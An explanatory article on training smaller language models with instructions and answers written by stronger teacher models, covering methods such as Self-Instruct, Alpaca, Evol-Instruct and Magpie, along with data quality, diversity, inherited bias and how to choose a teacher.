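# Training Smaller Models on Instructions and Answers Written by Stronger Ones: Quality, Diversity and Inherited Bias

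## What is teacher-written training data?

Teacher-written training data is text that one language model, the teacher, writes and that developers use to train another, the student. The teacher is usually the stronger and more expensive model, and the data usually consists of requests paired with replies. Since late 2022, such data has increasingly replaced example chatbot responses written by paid people. It is cheap, and it let university groups build chatbots that they could not have afforded to build with human-written data. However, the student also learns the teacher's mistakes and habits.

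### Base models and instruction tuning

A language model starts out as a base model, which developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). It isn't trained specifically to answer questions. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model with 175 billion parameters (also called weights, the numbers that training adjusts). In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gives the example of asking GPT-3 to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. The model might write about gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, because it predicts how a random web page containing that request would continue. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a starker example. Asked in French for a short story about a frog that travels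 back to ancient Greece, GPT-3 produced three more requests for stories, which would be a sensible continuation of a page of writing exercises but are useless as a reply.

Instruction tuning is the usual remedy. Developers train the base model further on pairs of instructions (the requests) and answers (the replies it should learn to reproduce). The effect can be large. In *SELF-INSTRUCT*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-3 on 119 language tasks it had not been tuned for, and scored it by how much its output overlapped with a reference answer. The base model mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text without stopping, and scored 6.8 out of 100. After tuning on about 52,000 generated instructions, it scored 39.9.

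Tuning may add abilities or only bring out those the base model already has. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) favours the second view. It argues that tuning "unlocked" what GPT-3 could already do, since the tuning used less than 2% of the computation and data of the original training and so could teach little that was new. In one of Ouyang's comparisons, human raters preferred the tuned model, InstructGPT, to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time, but only 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt also contained a few worked examples. A good prompt therefore recovered part of the difference without any training, which fits OpenAI's view. If OpenAI is right, tuning can bring out less in a small student with a weak base model, however good its teacher.

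### One training example, and what the student does with it

*Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) describes a small model that a Stanford group tuned on 52,000 examples written by text-davinci-003, one of OpenAI's instruction-tuned successors to GPT-3. A copy of the data is on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. One row has the instruction "Give three tips for staying healthy." The answer is a numbered list: eat a balanced diet with plenty of fruit and vegetables, exercise regularly, and get enough sleep on a consistent schedule. A fixed template surrounds the pair, with a sentence saying that an instruction follows and a heading over each part. Some rows also have a field for material that the instruction applies to, such as a word or a passage.

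The student learns from such a row by adjusting its weights so that the teacher's answer becomes more probable. In their survey of the field, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human*, give the standard loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here *x* is the instruction, *y* is the teacher's answer, *t* indexes the tokens of that answer, and θ is the student's weights. At each position the student is given the instruction and the teacher's answer so far, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If it assigns the teacher's next token a probability of one half, that position adds 0.69 to the loss; if it assigns one in a hundred, the position adds 4.6. Minimising the sum is the same as maximising the log-probability of the whole answer given the instruction.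 Developers commonly compute the loss on the answer alone. The Self-Instruct experiment, for instance, gave the instruction tokens a weight of zero so that the model learned to respond to requests rather than write them.

The formula has no term for whether the answer is true, or even whether it follows the instruction. The Alan Turing Institute's *Generating the prompts for experiments* reproduces an Alpaca row that asks for two similar-sounding words with different meanings to contrast with "Light". The teacher's answer is "Bright and Dim", which do not sound alike. Training pushes the student towards that answer exactly as it does towards the health tips.

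Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory, and many experiments use a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation or LoRA. It freezes each original weight matrix and trains a small addition to it. Where a layer used to compute *W*₀*x*, it now computes

$$h = W_0 x + BAx$$

with *B* and *A* two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is small. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and a rank of 16, this means training about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. The saving may have a price: the survey cites a comparison in which models tuned with LoRA did worse than fully tuned ones on the same data.

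### Four things a teacher can supply

A teacher model can write the instructions, write the answers, judge which answers are better, or provide its token probabilities. A project may use any one of these without the others, and each exposes the student to a different aspect of the teacher.

One model often writes both the instructions and the answers, but different models can write them. In *Unnatural Instructions*, Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) found that a base model could invent usable tasks, but a tuned model was needed to answer them. They trained each student model on 2,000 examples and varied which model wrote the instructions and which wrote the answers. When text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned model, wrote both, the student scored 48.7 on a set of held-out tasks. When base GPT-3 wrote the instructions and the tuned model wrote the answers, the score was 44.2. When GPT-3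 wrote both, the score fell to 4.1, mainly because GPT-3 often began with the right answer and then kept going and repeated itself.

Judgements come from a judge model, a model that scores answers or picks the better of two. Developers use judge models to evaluate students and also to train them. In preference optimisation the training data consists of an instruction with a pair of answers, one of them marked as better, and the mark may come from a person or from a model. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), maximises

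$$\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where π₀ gives the probabilities of the model before this stage of training and π_θ those of the model in training, *y_w* is the preferred answer and *y_l* the other, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a scaling constant. The expression grows when the preferred answer gains probability, relative to where it started, faster than the rejected one. A judge model can thus shape a student without having written a word of its training text.

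Token probabilities carry the most detail. A written answer records only the token that the teacher chose at each position, whereas the probabilities also record how close the alternatives came. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the corresponding loss at one position as

$$\ell(c_t) = -\sum_{a} q(a \mid c_t) \log \pi_\theta(a \mid c_t)$$

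with *c_t* the instruction and the text so far, *q* the teacher's probabilities, and the sum running over the whole vocabulary. If the teacher puts all its probability on one token, this reduces to one term of the loss on written answers. Otherwise the student also learns that, say, "drink water" would have been nearly as good an opening as "eat a balanced diet". The method needs access to the teacher's internal scores, and in this form a vocabulary that both models share, which rules it out for anyone who can only read a commercial model's text.

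Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model's outputs. In the classical form, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities. In the text-only form, which Song and Zheng call sequence-level distillation, the student trains on answers the teacher has written. In on-policy distillation, a later development, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it token by token.

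### What "alignment" means in this literature

Many of these papers use "aligning" in their titles in a limited sense. Ouyang and colleagues wanted a model that acts as its user intends, and in practice they counted a model as aligned if it was helpful, honest and harmless. These criteria can conflict. When a user asked for something potentially harmful, the labellers who produced the training data put helpfulness first, while those who rated the finished model put truthfulness and harmlessness first.

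Ouyang and colleagues use "alignment" in a narrower sense than is common elsewhere in AI safety, where it often means that a system's goals agree with human values even when the system is far more capable than the people overseeing it. They write that their procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves, and that it does not directly address the problems peculiar to superhuman systems. Most of the labellers were English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

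A student trained on teacher-written data learns to match the teacher's answers, which imperfectly reflect what one company's labellers preferred when the company tuned the teacher. The student can follow requests very well and still pick up preferences that its own developers never considered.

### From paid contractors to strong models

To train InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through a screening test, wrote detailed guidelines for them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors wrote answers to about 13,000 instructions for the first stage of training, and ranked the model's answers to 33,000 for the next. OpenAI could afford this because the data and the tuning together cost a fraction of what GPT-3 itself had cost. Other groups had neither the budget nor a stream of real customer requests to draw on, and OpenAI did not publish its data. Even OpenAI's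 researchers thought it prohibitively expensive to have people supervise a model on every task it performs.

Two papers in December 2022 proposed having a model write the training data. *Self-Instruct* started from 175 human-written seed tasks and used the base model GPT-3 (not ChatGPT, as the 2023 survey states) to extend them to 52,445 instructions with answers, for around 600 dollars. The student was also GPT-3, so the method was at first a way for a model to learn from its own output. But Wang and colleagues also replaced all the answers with new ones from text-davinci-003, the best general-purpose model they had access to, and GPT-3 tuned on these did 10% better in human evaluation. *Unnatural Instructions*, the other paper, used a tuned teacher from the start. Honovich and colleagues reported that a generated example cost two cents, and estimated that a human-written one would cost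 50 cents to a dollar. For their 64,000 training examples, that is about 1,300 dollars instead of at least 32,000.

Alpaca made the method widely known in March 2023. Taori and colleagues simplified the Self-Instruct procedure, paid OpenAI less than 500 dollars for the text, and spent less than 100 more to tune LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with seven billion parameters. In a blind comparison with its teacher, Alpaca won 90 times and lost 89. The result deserves some caution because the judges were five of the student authors and the test questions came from the Self-Instruct project. Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research, in part because OpenAI's terms of use prohibited using its output to develop competing models.

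Later that month, LMSYS built *Vicuna* (2023) by tuning a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. The tuning cost about 300 dollars. People had written the instructions, and only the answers came from a teacher. GPT-4 wrote the 80 test questions and, as the judge model, gave Vicuna 92% of ChatGPT's total score. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code.

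By the middle of 2023 there was enough of this work that Wang and colleagues gave it its own heading in their survey, "Instructions From Strong LLMs" (large language models), next to instructions from humans. They define an "instruction" as the request together with the reply, which makes the two sources harder to separate. They list the conversations used to train Vicuna as human-written, because people typed the requests, and also as dialogues obtained from strong models.

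### Errors, sameness and inherited bias

The method has had three problems since its first year. The most obvious is that teachers make mistakes. Self-Instruct had one of its authors check 200 generated examples, and only 54% were valid in every part. Alpaca named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which it had not been since 1974, and its developers found that it made things up more noticeably than its teacher did. A student can also make errors that its teacher would not have made, so the data may not be to blame for every mistake.

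Sameness is harder to see because it only shows when examples are compared. In *Surveying the Effects of Quality, Diversity, and Complexity in Synthetic Data*, Havrilla, Dai and colleagues (2024) treat quality as the correctness of examples with respect to a target task, and diversity as how widely the examples range and how much they differ from one another. Improving one often reduces the other. A developer who keeps only the safest outputs of a strong model may end up with thousands of good answers to nearly the same question. In an early test cited in the 2023 survey, ChatGPT produced thousands of jokes from only 25 patterns.

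Bias inheritance occurs when a teacher's systematic tendencies pass to the student through the training data. Alpaca's answers were typically shorter than ChatGPT's, which Taori and colleagues attributed to the short answers text-davinci-003 wrote. Brevity does little harm, but a stereotype or political slant could reach the student in the same way, because the loss function treats all regularities in the teacher's text alike. Self-Instruct raised this concern in 2022, citing stereotypes about gender and race, and reported a mild case of bias in its own data. When GPT-3 was asked to invent sentences for a task about detecting grammatical errors, it usually wrote grammatical ones. Each sentence could be a valid example, so someone checking them one at a time would have missed the imbalance, which appears only when the labels are counted.

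## How does a strong model write new instructions?

A language model given the same prompt every time tends to write similar instructions. Random sampling, in which the model picks each token partly by chance, usually adds only limited variety on its own, according to *Scaling Synthetic Data Creation with 1,000,000,000 Personas* (Ge, Chan and colleagues, 2024). Most methods therefore change the prompt between calls. They differ in what they change and how much of it people have to supply.

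### Growing a list from human seeds

Self-Instruct changes the examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues, with their labmates at the University of Washington, wrote 175 seed tasks, each an instruction with one worked example. Twenty-five were classification tasks, such as deciding whether an email is a promotion, where the answer comes from a small fixed set.

Each round starts by drawing eight instructions from the pool, normally six written by humans and two that the model generated earlier. The prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:", lists the eight as Task 1 to Task 8, and ends with "Task 9:". The unfinished list suits the teacher, the base model GPT-3, because its natural continuation is another task. GPT-3 writes until it stops on its own, hits a length limit or reaches Task 16, so one call produces at most seven new instructions.

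GPT-3 then sorts the new instructions into classification tasks and other tasks. A second prompt contains 12 seed instructions labeled as classification and 19 labeled as not, followed by the new instruction for GPT-3 to label. For example, "Select the oldest person from the list" counts as classification, but "Rank these countries by their population" does not.

The order in which GPT-3 writes the rest of the example depends on whether the task is classification. For most tasks, it writes the input first (the material that the instruction applies to, if there is any) and then the answer. For classification tasks, it writes the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one. Wang and colleagues introduced this reversal to correct the imbalance in GPT-3's grammar-checking examples. If the label "ungrammatical" is already in the text, GPT-3 is likely to write a faulty sentence next.

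Next come the filters. Simple rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, instructions that are too long or too short, and examples whose answer only repeats the input. The filter against repetition admits a new instruction only if its ROUGE-L similarity to every instruction already in the pool is below 0.7. ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. If LCS is the length of that series, and *m* and *n* are the lengths of the two instructions in words, the usual form of the score is

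$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2 \times \text{LCS}}{m + n}$$

The filter enforces diversity of wording, and only indirectly diversity of topic. Suppose the pool contains "Give three tips for staying healthy" (six words) and GPT-3 generates "Give three tips for staying safe online" (seven words). Their longest common subsequence, "Give three tips for staying", has five words, so the score is 10/13, or 0.77. The filter rejects the new instruction, although online safety is a different topic. "List some ways to keep in good health" shares no words with the first instruction, so it would score 0 against it and pass the filter, although it means nearly the same thing.

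Surviving instructions go into the pool and can be used as examples in later prompts. Because six of the eight examples are always human-written, new instructions cannot drift very far from the seeds in any one round. No step checks whether an answer is true, but the prompts for writing inputs and answers use only the original seed tasks, so GPT-3's wrong answers are never used as examples for later ones. The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, since some instructions had several inputs.

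Later accounts often misstate which model wrote this data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites Self-Instruct as a demonstration that a stronger proprietary model can teach smaller open ones, which describes Alpaca better. The difference matters because a base model such as GPT-3 has to be given an unfinished list to continue, while a tuned model can be told what to write.

Alpaca modified the Self-Instruct method, and the project's README, *stanford alpaca*, lists the changes. Alpaca replaced GPT-3 with the tuned model text-davinci-003, used a new prompt that spelled out the requirements for the instructions, and generated 20 instructions per call. It kept the 175 seeds but generated one example per instruction instead of two or three. It also dropped the sorting step, and with it the protection against lopsided labels. Generating the text cost under $500, compared with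 about $600 for Self-Instruct, but Self-Instruct produced about 30,000 more examples, so the saving per example is less clear.

The seed list has stayed in use longer than either model. *REFINE-AF* (2025) used the same 175 tasks with open models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. Generating 15,000 instructions took about 20 days on a single graphics processor.

### Rewriting instructions to make them harder

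Self-Instruct cannot control how difficult its new instructions are. *WizardLM* (2023) introduced Evol-Instruct, in which a teacher model, ChatGPT, rewrites existing instructions. ChatGPT receives one instruction and one of six prompts, chosen at random with equal probability. Five of the prompts ask it to make the instruction harder by adding a constraint, widening or deepening the question, replacing general concepts with specific ones, requiring more steps of reasoning, or attaching structured material such as a table or code. The sixth broadens the dataset by asking for a new instruction in the same domain, of similar length and difficulty but on a rarer topic.

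Deepening an instruction might turn "Give three tips for staying healthy" into "Give three tips for staying healthy, each of which a night-shift worker could follow in under ten minutes a day." Broadening it might produce a new one, such as "How can a solo sailor avoid scurvy?" Under the deepening prompts, the new version should be only "a bit harder to handle" and can add 10 to 20 words, because a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the student model worse at ordinary ones. The next round starts from the rewritten version, so difficulty builds gradually.

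ChatGPT also answers each new instruction, and a set of rules then filters out failures. One rule removes rewrites that ChatGPT judges equivalent to the original. Another removes instructions that copy phrases such as "given prompt" from the rewriting prompt. A third removes instructions whose answers contain "sorry" and have fewer than 80 words, on the assumption that the instructions were too hard. This keeps the dataset within the teacher's abilities and incidentally drops short refusals. When a rewrite fails, the old instruction returns to the pool for another attempt. Four rounds, using 624,000 calls to ChatGPT, expanded Alpaca's 52,000 instructions into a dataset of 250,000.

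People supply the original seeds, through Alpaca, and the six rewriting prompts, which contain their ideas about what makes a task hard. The model does the rest, and it need not be especially strong. *Smaller Language Models Are Better Instruction Evolvers* (2024) compared Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters as rewriters. Students trained on the smaller model's instructions did better on IFEval, a test of following precise requirements. In the same experiments, overcomplicated instructions lowered the students' performance, which supports *WizardLM*'s caution about difficulty.

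### Topics, personas and documents

Both methods depend on an initial collection of instructions, which Ge and colleagues at Tencent argue limits how varied the new instructions can be. An alternative is to put a different topic in the prompt each time. This works in a narrow field such as mathematics, where someone can list most of the concepts, but Ge and colleagues consider it impractical to list everything that people might ask about.

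Ge and colleagues change the person for whom the model writes. They show a model a passage from the web and ask who would be likely to read, write, like or dislike it. For example, a clinical guideline on giving injections to children leads to a paediatric nurse. A second prompt asks who is close to that person, which leads to a child with a chronic illness or a sales representative for medical supplies. This step, repeated up to six times, adds people who write little on the web. They then remove near-duplicates, first by shared words and then by similarity of meaning, which leaves just over a billion personas, each described in a sentence or two.

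A persona can be added to almost any prompt for generating instructions. Given the persona of a driver at a removals company, the model wrote a request for step-by-step instructions on moving a grand piano from a third-floor flat to the ground floor. If the persona is a nurse who vaccinates children, a prompt for an instruction about staying healthy might yield "How can I avoid catching colds from the children I vaccinate?" The model infers the personas from web text, which people supply unknowingly, and then writes the instructions. The personas are therefore the model's guesses about who reads a given page, and they may not match its actual readers.

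A model can also use a document itself as the seed. From the same guideline, it might write "According to this guideline, what should a nurse check before giving an injection?" Unlike the persona method, this one keeps the facts in the document, so a checker can compare the answer with the source. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a version for very long documents, used in a late stage of training the base model. A program splits a scientific paper into sections, finds the most distinctive noun phrases in each, and collects eight snippets for every phrase. A tuned model then turns these into tasks in one of twelve forms, including a school quiz, a debate and a dinner party. Another kind of task is to count how often a given word occurs in the section. The program is needed because no available model could read the whole document well enough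 to write such tasks unaided.

### Starting from the answer

Instruction backtranslation starts with the answer instead of the instruction. A model is given a text that a person has written and writes an instruction that the text would answer. *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) borrowed the name from machine translation, where researchers take good sentences in the target language and generate source sentences for them.

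Li and colleagues, at Meta, began with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and answers from Open Assistant, a public dataset of conversations. They trained a LLaMA base model to predict each instruction from its answer. They then used the model to write instructions for 502,000 passages from web pages, each the text under a heading. For a passage that recommends vegetables, exercise and regular sleep, it might write "Give three tips for staying healthy."

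Many of the resulting pairs were poor, because many web passages do not answer any sensible request and some of the invented instructions did not fit. A second copy of LLaMA, trained on the 3,200 pairs to answer instructions, therefore rated every new pair on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues trained an improved model on the best pairs, used it to rate every pair again, and kept 41,821, about one in twelve. Without this selection, adding more pairs did not improve the student.

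This method relies more on people than the others do. People write every answer and the initial pairs, while the model writes the instructions and chooses which pairs to keep. No stronger teacher is involved, so the student's answers resemble web pages instead of another chatbot's answers. Li and colleagues marked the difference in training by adding a sentence to each example directing the student to answer either like an AI assistant or with knowledge from web search.

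### An empty user turn

*Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) removed the seeds. A tuned model receives every conversation in a fixed template, where the user's message normally sits between a marker that opens the user's turn and another that opens the model's. Magpie supplies only the first marker and lets the model continue. Since the model predicts text at any position, it writes what a user might have typed, such as "What material should I use to build a nest?" Magpie then sends this instruction back to the model in the ordinary way and records the answer.

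It is somewhat surprising that this works, because developers often compute the loss on the answers alone, which gives the model no direct training in writing instructions. Xu and colleagues report that Magpie produces good instructions even from models trained this way. They suggest that the model implicitly memorises the distribution of instructions, but leave the question open.

This procedure does not take the request for health tips as input. To get a similar request, one could keep sampling until one appears, or add a system prompt (text placed before the conversation) that describes a health advice chatbot and the questions it might receive. Xu and colleagues used such system prompts to obtain instructions about mathematics and instructions in Chinese.

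With this method, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 running on four graphics processors wrote three million instructions in about an hour and a half and answered them in another 50 hours, at a cost of 12 cents per thousand examples. The method requires control over the template, which commercial services may not allow, so Xu and colleagues used models with public weights.

Magpie uses one fixed prompt and relies on sampling for variety, which the work of Ge and colleagues suggests should work badly. Its prompt, an empty user turn, probably leads to less repetition than one such as "write a maths problem", because it doesn't limit what the user might ask. Xu and colleagues mapped instructions by similarity of meaning and found that Magpie's covered the areas occupied by Alpaca's and Evol-Instruct's, though they still had to remove repeats. Because people contribute nothing directly, the topics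 depend on the model and therefore on what its developers trained it on. More than half of the instructions were requests for information and few called for reasoning, which left student models weak at mathematics until Xu and colleagues added 150,000 examples on mathematics, code and reasoning.

### Instructions from real users

Instead of having a model invent instructions, developers can collect ones that users have written. Vicuna's training conversations came from the site ShareGPT. WildChat is a larger collection, with 652,000 conversations in the version that Xu and colleagues used. In both, only the answers come from a model. Users' instructions reflect real needs, including some that a developer would not think of, but they can also contain toxic material, and nobody controls their difficulty. *WizardLM* reports that most ShareGPT instructions were easy or moderately difficult, and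 suggests that this is because few of the people writing them were experts and complex requests take effort to write. However, ChatGPT rated the difficulty, and it had also written the harder instructions used for comparison.

Experiments have given conflicting results on which kind makes the better student. *WizardLM* trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on 70,000 of its own examples, as many as Vicuna had from ShareGPT. Human raters preferred it to Vicuna by 12.4 percentage points on the *WizardLM* team's own test set and by 3.8 on Vicuna's. A year later, Xu and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on several datasets. The table gives the share of comparisons each student won against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by a GPT model and corrected for answer length.

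| Training data | Source of the instructions | Conversations | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct, redone with Llama 3 8B | model, from seeds | 100,000 | 7.2% |
| Evol-Instruct | model, by rewriting | 143,000 | 8.5% |
| ShareGPT | users | 112,000 | 9.7% |
| WildChat | users | 652,000 | 14.6% |
| Magpie with Llama 3 8B, unfiltered | model, from an empty turn | 300,000 | 22.0% |

Here the user-written instructions did better than the rewritten ones, even though the Evol-Instruct dataset was larger than ShareGPT. Different models wrote the answers, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the instructions. The fairest comparison is between Self-Instruct and Magpie, because the same Llama model produced both datasets. The gap between them is large, although Magpie had three times as many examples. On a set of seven standard tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning, the students trained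 on Evol-Instruct, ShareGPT, WildChat and a filtered version of the Magpie data all averaged between 61 and 63. The differences between these datasets affected how well the students chatted, as judged by a GPT model, much more than their test scores.

Real instructions can also serve as patterns for new ones. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns users' questions and requests into templates and matches them with documents from base models' training data. "Give three tips for staying healthy" could become "Give some tips for ___", and a page on beekeeping might fill the blank with "getting bees through the winter". The answer comes largely from the page, as in backtranslation, and a judge model removes bad pairs. People have therefore written most of both the instruction and the answer, and the model mainly fits them together.

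### Published recipes in 2025 and 2026

Recent open recipes combine several of these sources. The instruction-tuning data for Olmo 3 has about 2.15 million examples, according to *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), which reused it. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces a breakdown in which WildChat supplies 302,406 examples, about a seventh of the total. Three persona-seeded sets, covering algebra, school-level word problems and Python programming, add about 105,000. Another 136,833 examples teach the student to follow precise requirements, and 227,579 teach it to use software tools, a skill that hardly appeared in the datasets of 2023.

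NVIDIA's published data relies heavily on existing material as seeds. *EngGPT2* (2026) describes one set, for which Qwen3 and DeepSeek models expanded good mathematics and science questions over several rounds and wrote more questions from university-level texts. Anyone who distributes a model trained on this set has to comply with both Qwen's and DeepSeek's licence terms, so the teachers' owners keep some control over its use, as OpenAI did with Alpaca. Three later NVIDIA sets appear in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026). One contains synthetic dialogues in several languages, another contains multiple-choice science questions, and the third starts from GitHub issues, where programmers report bugs or request changes. Each instruction in the third set gives the student the text of the issue and parts of the program. The task is to find the files that need editing, propose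 a fix, or write a test that reproduces the problem.

Such tasks are part of a wider move towards agents, models that work through many steps with tools. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on one of its small models, describes varied new tuning data, with an emphasis on agent tasks that take several steps or conversation turns. Writing instructions for these tasks also means providing files or tools for the student to use, which a list of 175 one-line seeds could not provide.

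Developers have also become wary of having a model write text without source documents. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes 486 billion tokens of synthetic text for training base models, all rephrased from existing documents. The paper presents rephrasing as a precaution against the degradation that can follow when models train on other models' output, and contrasts it with sampling repeatedly from one fixed prompt.

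The older sources remain in use alongside the new ones. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (October 2026) drew on Olmo 3's preference optimisation data, which includes about 27,000 pairs from WildChat and other chat data and nearly 30,000 from persona-seeded sets. Instructions average 404 tokens in the chat group and 59 in the persona-seeded set for precise requirements.

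## How are the answers produced, and which teacher should write them?

Once a developer has a list of instructions, the simplest way to get answers is to send each instruction to the teacher and save the reply. The choice of teacher can change the student a good deal. Peng, Li and colleagues tested this in *Instruction Tuning with GPT-4* (2023). They replaced text-davinci-003's answers to Alpaca's 52,000 instructions with new ones from GPT-4, then tuned LLaMA 7B on the result, following Alpaca's training schedule.

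GPT-4's answers tended to be longer than the old ones. Peng and colleagues also reduced each answer to its main verb and object, and found fewer rare combinations in GPT-4's answers. They suggest that Alpaca's filter against similar instructions caused this, but both sets answer the same instructions, so the filter can't explain the difference. GPT-4 may have used a narrower range of phrasing.

Crowdworkers compared the two students on 252 instructions and rated the GPT-4-taught student more helpful 54% of the time and Alpaca 20%. Most comparisons on honesty and harmlessness were ties, with Alpaca slightly ahead, so the better teacher made the student more helpful but not noticeably more truthful. The crowdworkers also rated the GPT-4-taught student about level with GPT-4 itself. When GPT-4 was the judge, on Vicuna's 80 questions, the student still scored below the large commercial chatbots.

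Alpaca scored higher on average than both GPT-4 and GPT-4's student on 9,000 tasks from *Unnatural Instructions*, where answers were scored by word overlap with reference answers. Many of the reference answers are only a word or two long, and GPT-4 and its student tended to add conversational words around the right answer. On tasks with longer reference answers, GPT-4 and its student scored higher than Alpaca. The student had picked up GPT-4's chattiness along with its helpfulness, and whether that counted as an improvement depended on the test.

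### Getting better answers from the same teacher

A developer who can't get a stronger teacher can still change the prompt. In their survey, Wang and colleagues describe how Microsoft made the data for Orca, a 2023 model. The instructions came from FLAN, a collection that recasts older language tests as instructions, and many of them required reasoning. Each prompt to GPT-4 also included a direction such as "think step-by-step and justify your response". Without this direction, a teacher asked whether 91 is prime might answer "No". With it, the teacher would probably try a few divisors and find that 91 is 7 × 13. The loss covers every token of the answer, so the student trains on the working as well as the conclusion. Orca outperformed several strong open models of its time, although how far this answers the critics of imitation is a separate question.

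Other prompts include guidance on what makes a good answer. One project's prompt contained 16 hand-written principles for useful, ethical and reliable answers, along with five worked examples in which the model identifies the relevant principles before replying. Another project had the model describe a suitable expert, such as a family doctor for a request for health tips, and then answer as that expert. A third approach leaves the prompt unchanged but trains the student on fewer instructions. A judge model compares the student's answer with the teacher's, and the developer keeps an instruction only if the student's answer is worse.

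All of these methods produce single exchanges, but chatbots also need examples of longer conversations. Vicuna used real ones, while in self-chat the teacher writes both sides. One project took questions from popular question-and-answer websites and had ChatGPT discuss each with itself for four turns. CAMEL, a similar method, explicitly assigns one copy of the model the role of user and another the role of assistant, and a person supplies only the topic. Self-chat is cheap, but the imagined user is as articulate as the assistant, and real users often aren't.

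For languages other than English, the developer can translate before or after the teacher answers. In post-answering, the developer translates the instruction and the teacher answers in the target language. In post-translating, the teacher answers in English and the developer translates both the instruction and the answer. Wang and colleagues note that post-answering can preserve cultural detail, while post-translating draws on the teacher's better English. For example, when asked for three tips for staying healthy, a teacher answering in Chinese may be more likely to recommend foods that Chinese readers eat. Peng and colleagues compared the two orders for GPT-4 in Chinese, again with GPT-4 as the judge, and the translated answers scored higher. However, they had used post-answering for their own Chinese training data. The comparison dates from 2023, and teachers with better Chinese may since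 have narrowed the gap.

### Is the strongest teacher the best one?

Developers have usually assumed that stronger models make better teachers. Meta, for example, tuned its 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model on answers from its largest model, which had 405 billion parameters. Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested the assumption in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning*, using twenty teachers from seven model families. They took 100,000 instructions from Magpie, which the group had made earlier, and had the nineteen teachers with public weights answer all of them. They then trained a separate copy of each of five base models, which had between 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, on each teacher's answers. They tested the twentieth teacher, GPT-4, in a separate comparison.

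GPT judges then compared the students' answers with those of GPT-4 versions on two tests. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 instructions representative of real use and corrects for answer length, and Arena-Hard has 500 difficult instructions. The table gives the students' average win rate across the two tests, in percent, for seven of the teachers.

| Teacher | Qwen2 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 Minitron 4B |
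|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 10.9 | 16.6 | 10.8 | 13.6 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 4.7 | 11.5 | 14.9 | 9.1 | 12.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.8 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 5.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.4 | 6.5 | 10.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 9.0 | 16.1 | 8.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 4.3 | 7.8 | 15.8 | 7.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5.3 | 11.7 | 18.8 | 10.4 | 15.0 |

Within a model family, a larger teacher often produces a worse student than a medium-sized one, a pattern Xu and colleagues call the Larger Models' Paradox. When they retrained the Minitron student on four different samples of the instructions, its average ranged from 12.5 to 13.4, so the order of the two Llama teachers, which never differ by a full point, may be chance. Gemma 2 9B's advantage over the larger Gemma 2 model is less likely to be chance, at 1.4 points or more for three of the five students. But the largest Qwen2.5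 model was one of the two best teachers overall. The clearest result in the table is that size predicts little across families. The Llama model with 405 billion parameters was a much worse teacher than a Gemma model with 9 billion, for every student.

Two students, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 3B, did best with answers from the instruction-tuned version of the same model. In a separate comparison, GPT-4 came last of seven teachers. Xu and colleagues suspect that the judges scored its answers low for being too short, but GPT-4 also came last on the length-corrected score, so length is probably not the whole explanation. They also had Gemma 2 9B write five answers to each instruction and scored them with a reward model (a model trained to give scores that reflect people's preferences). The Minitron student averaged 13.9 when trained on the best of the five answers, 13.8 when trained on one sampled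 at random, and 12.0 when trained on the worst.

Their explanation is compatibility. A university textbook may be excellent and still be the wrong book for a child. They turn this into a measure, the compatibility-adjusted reward, which a developer can compute before training anything:

$$\text{CAR}(D, \theta) = \frac{r(D)}{1 + \beta \, L(D, \theta)}$$

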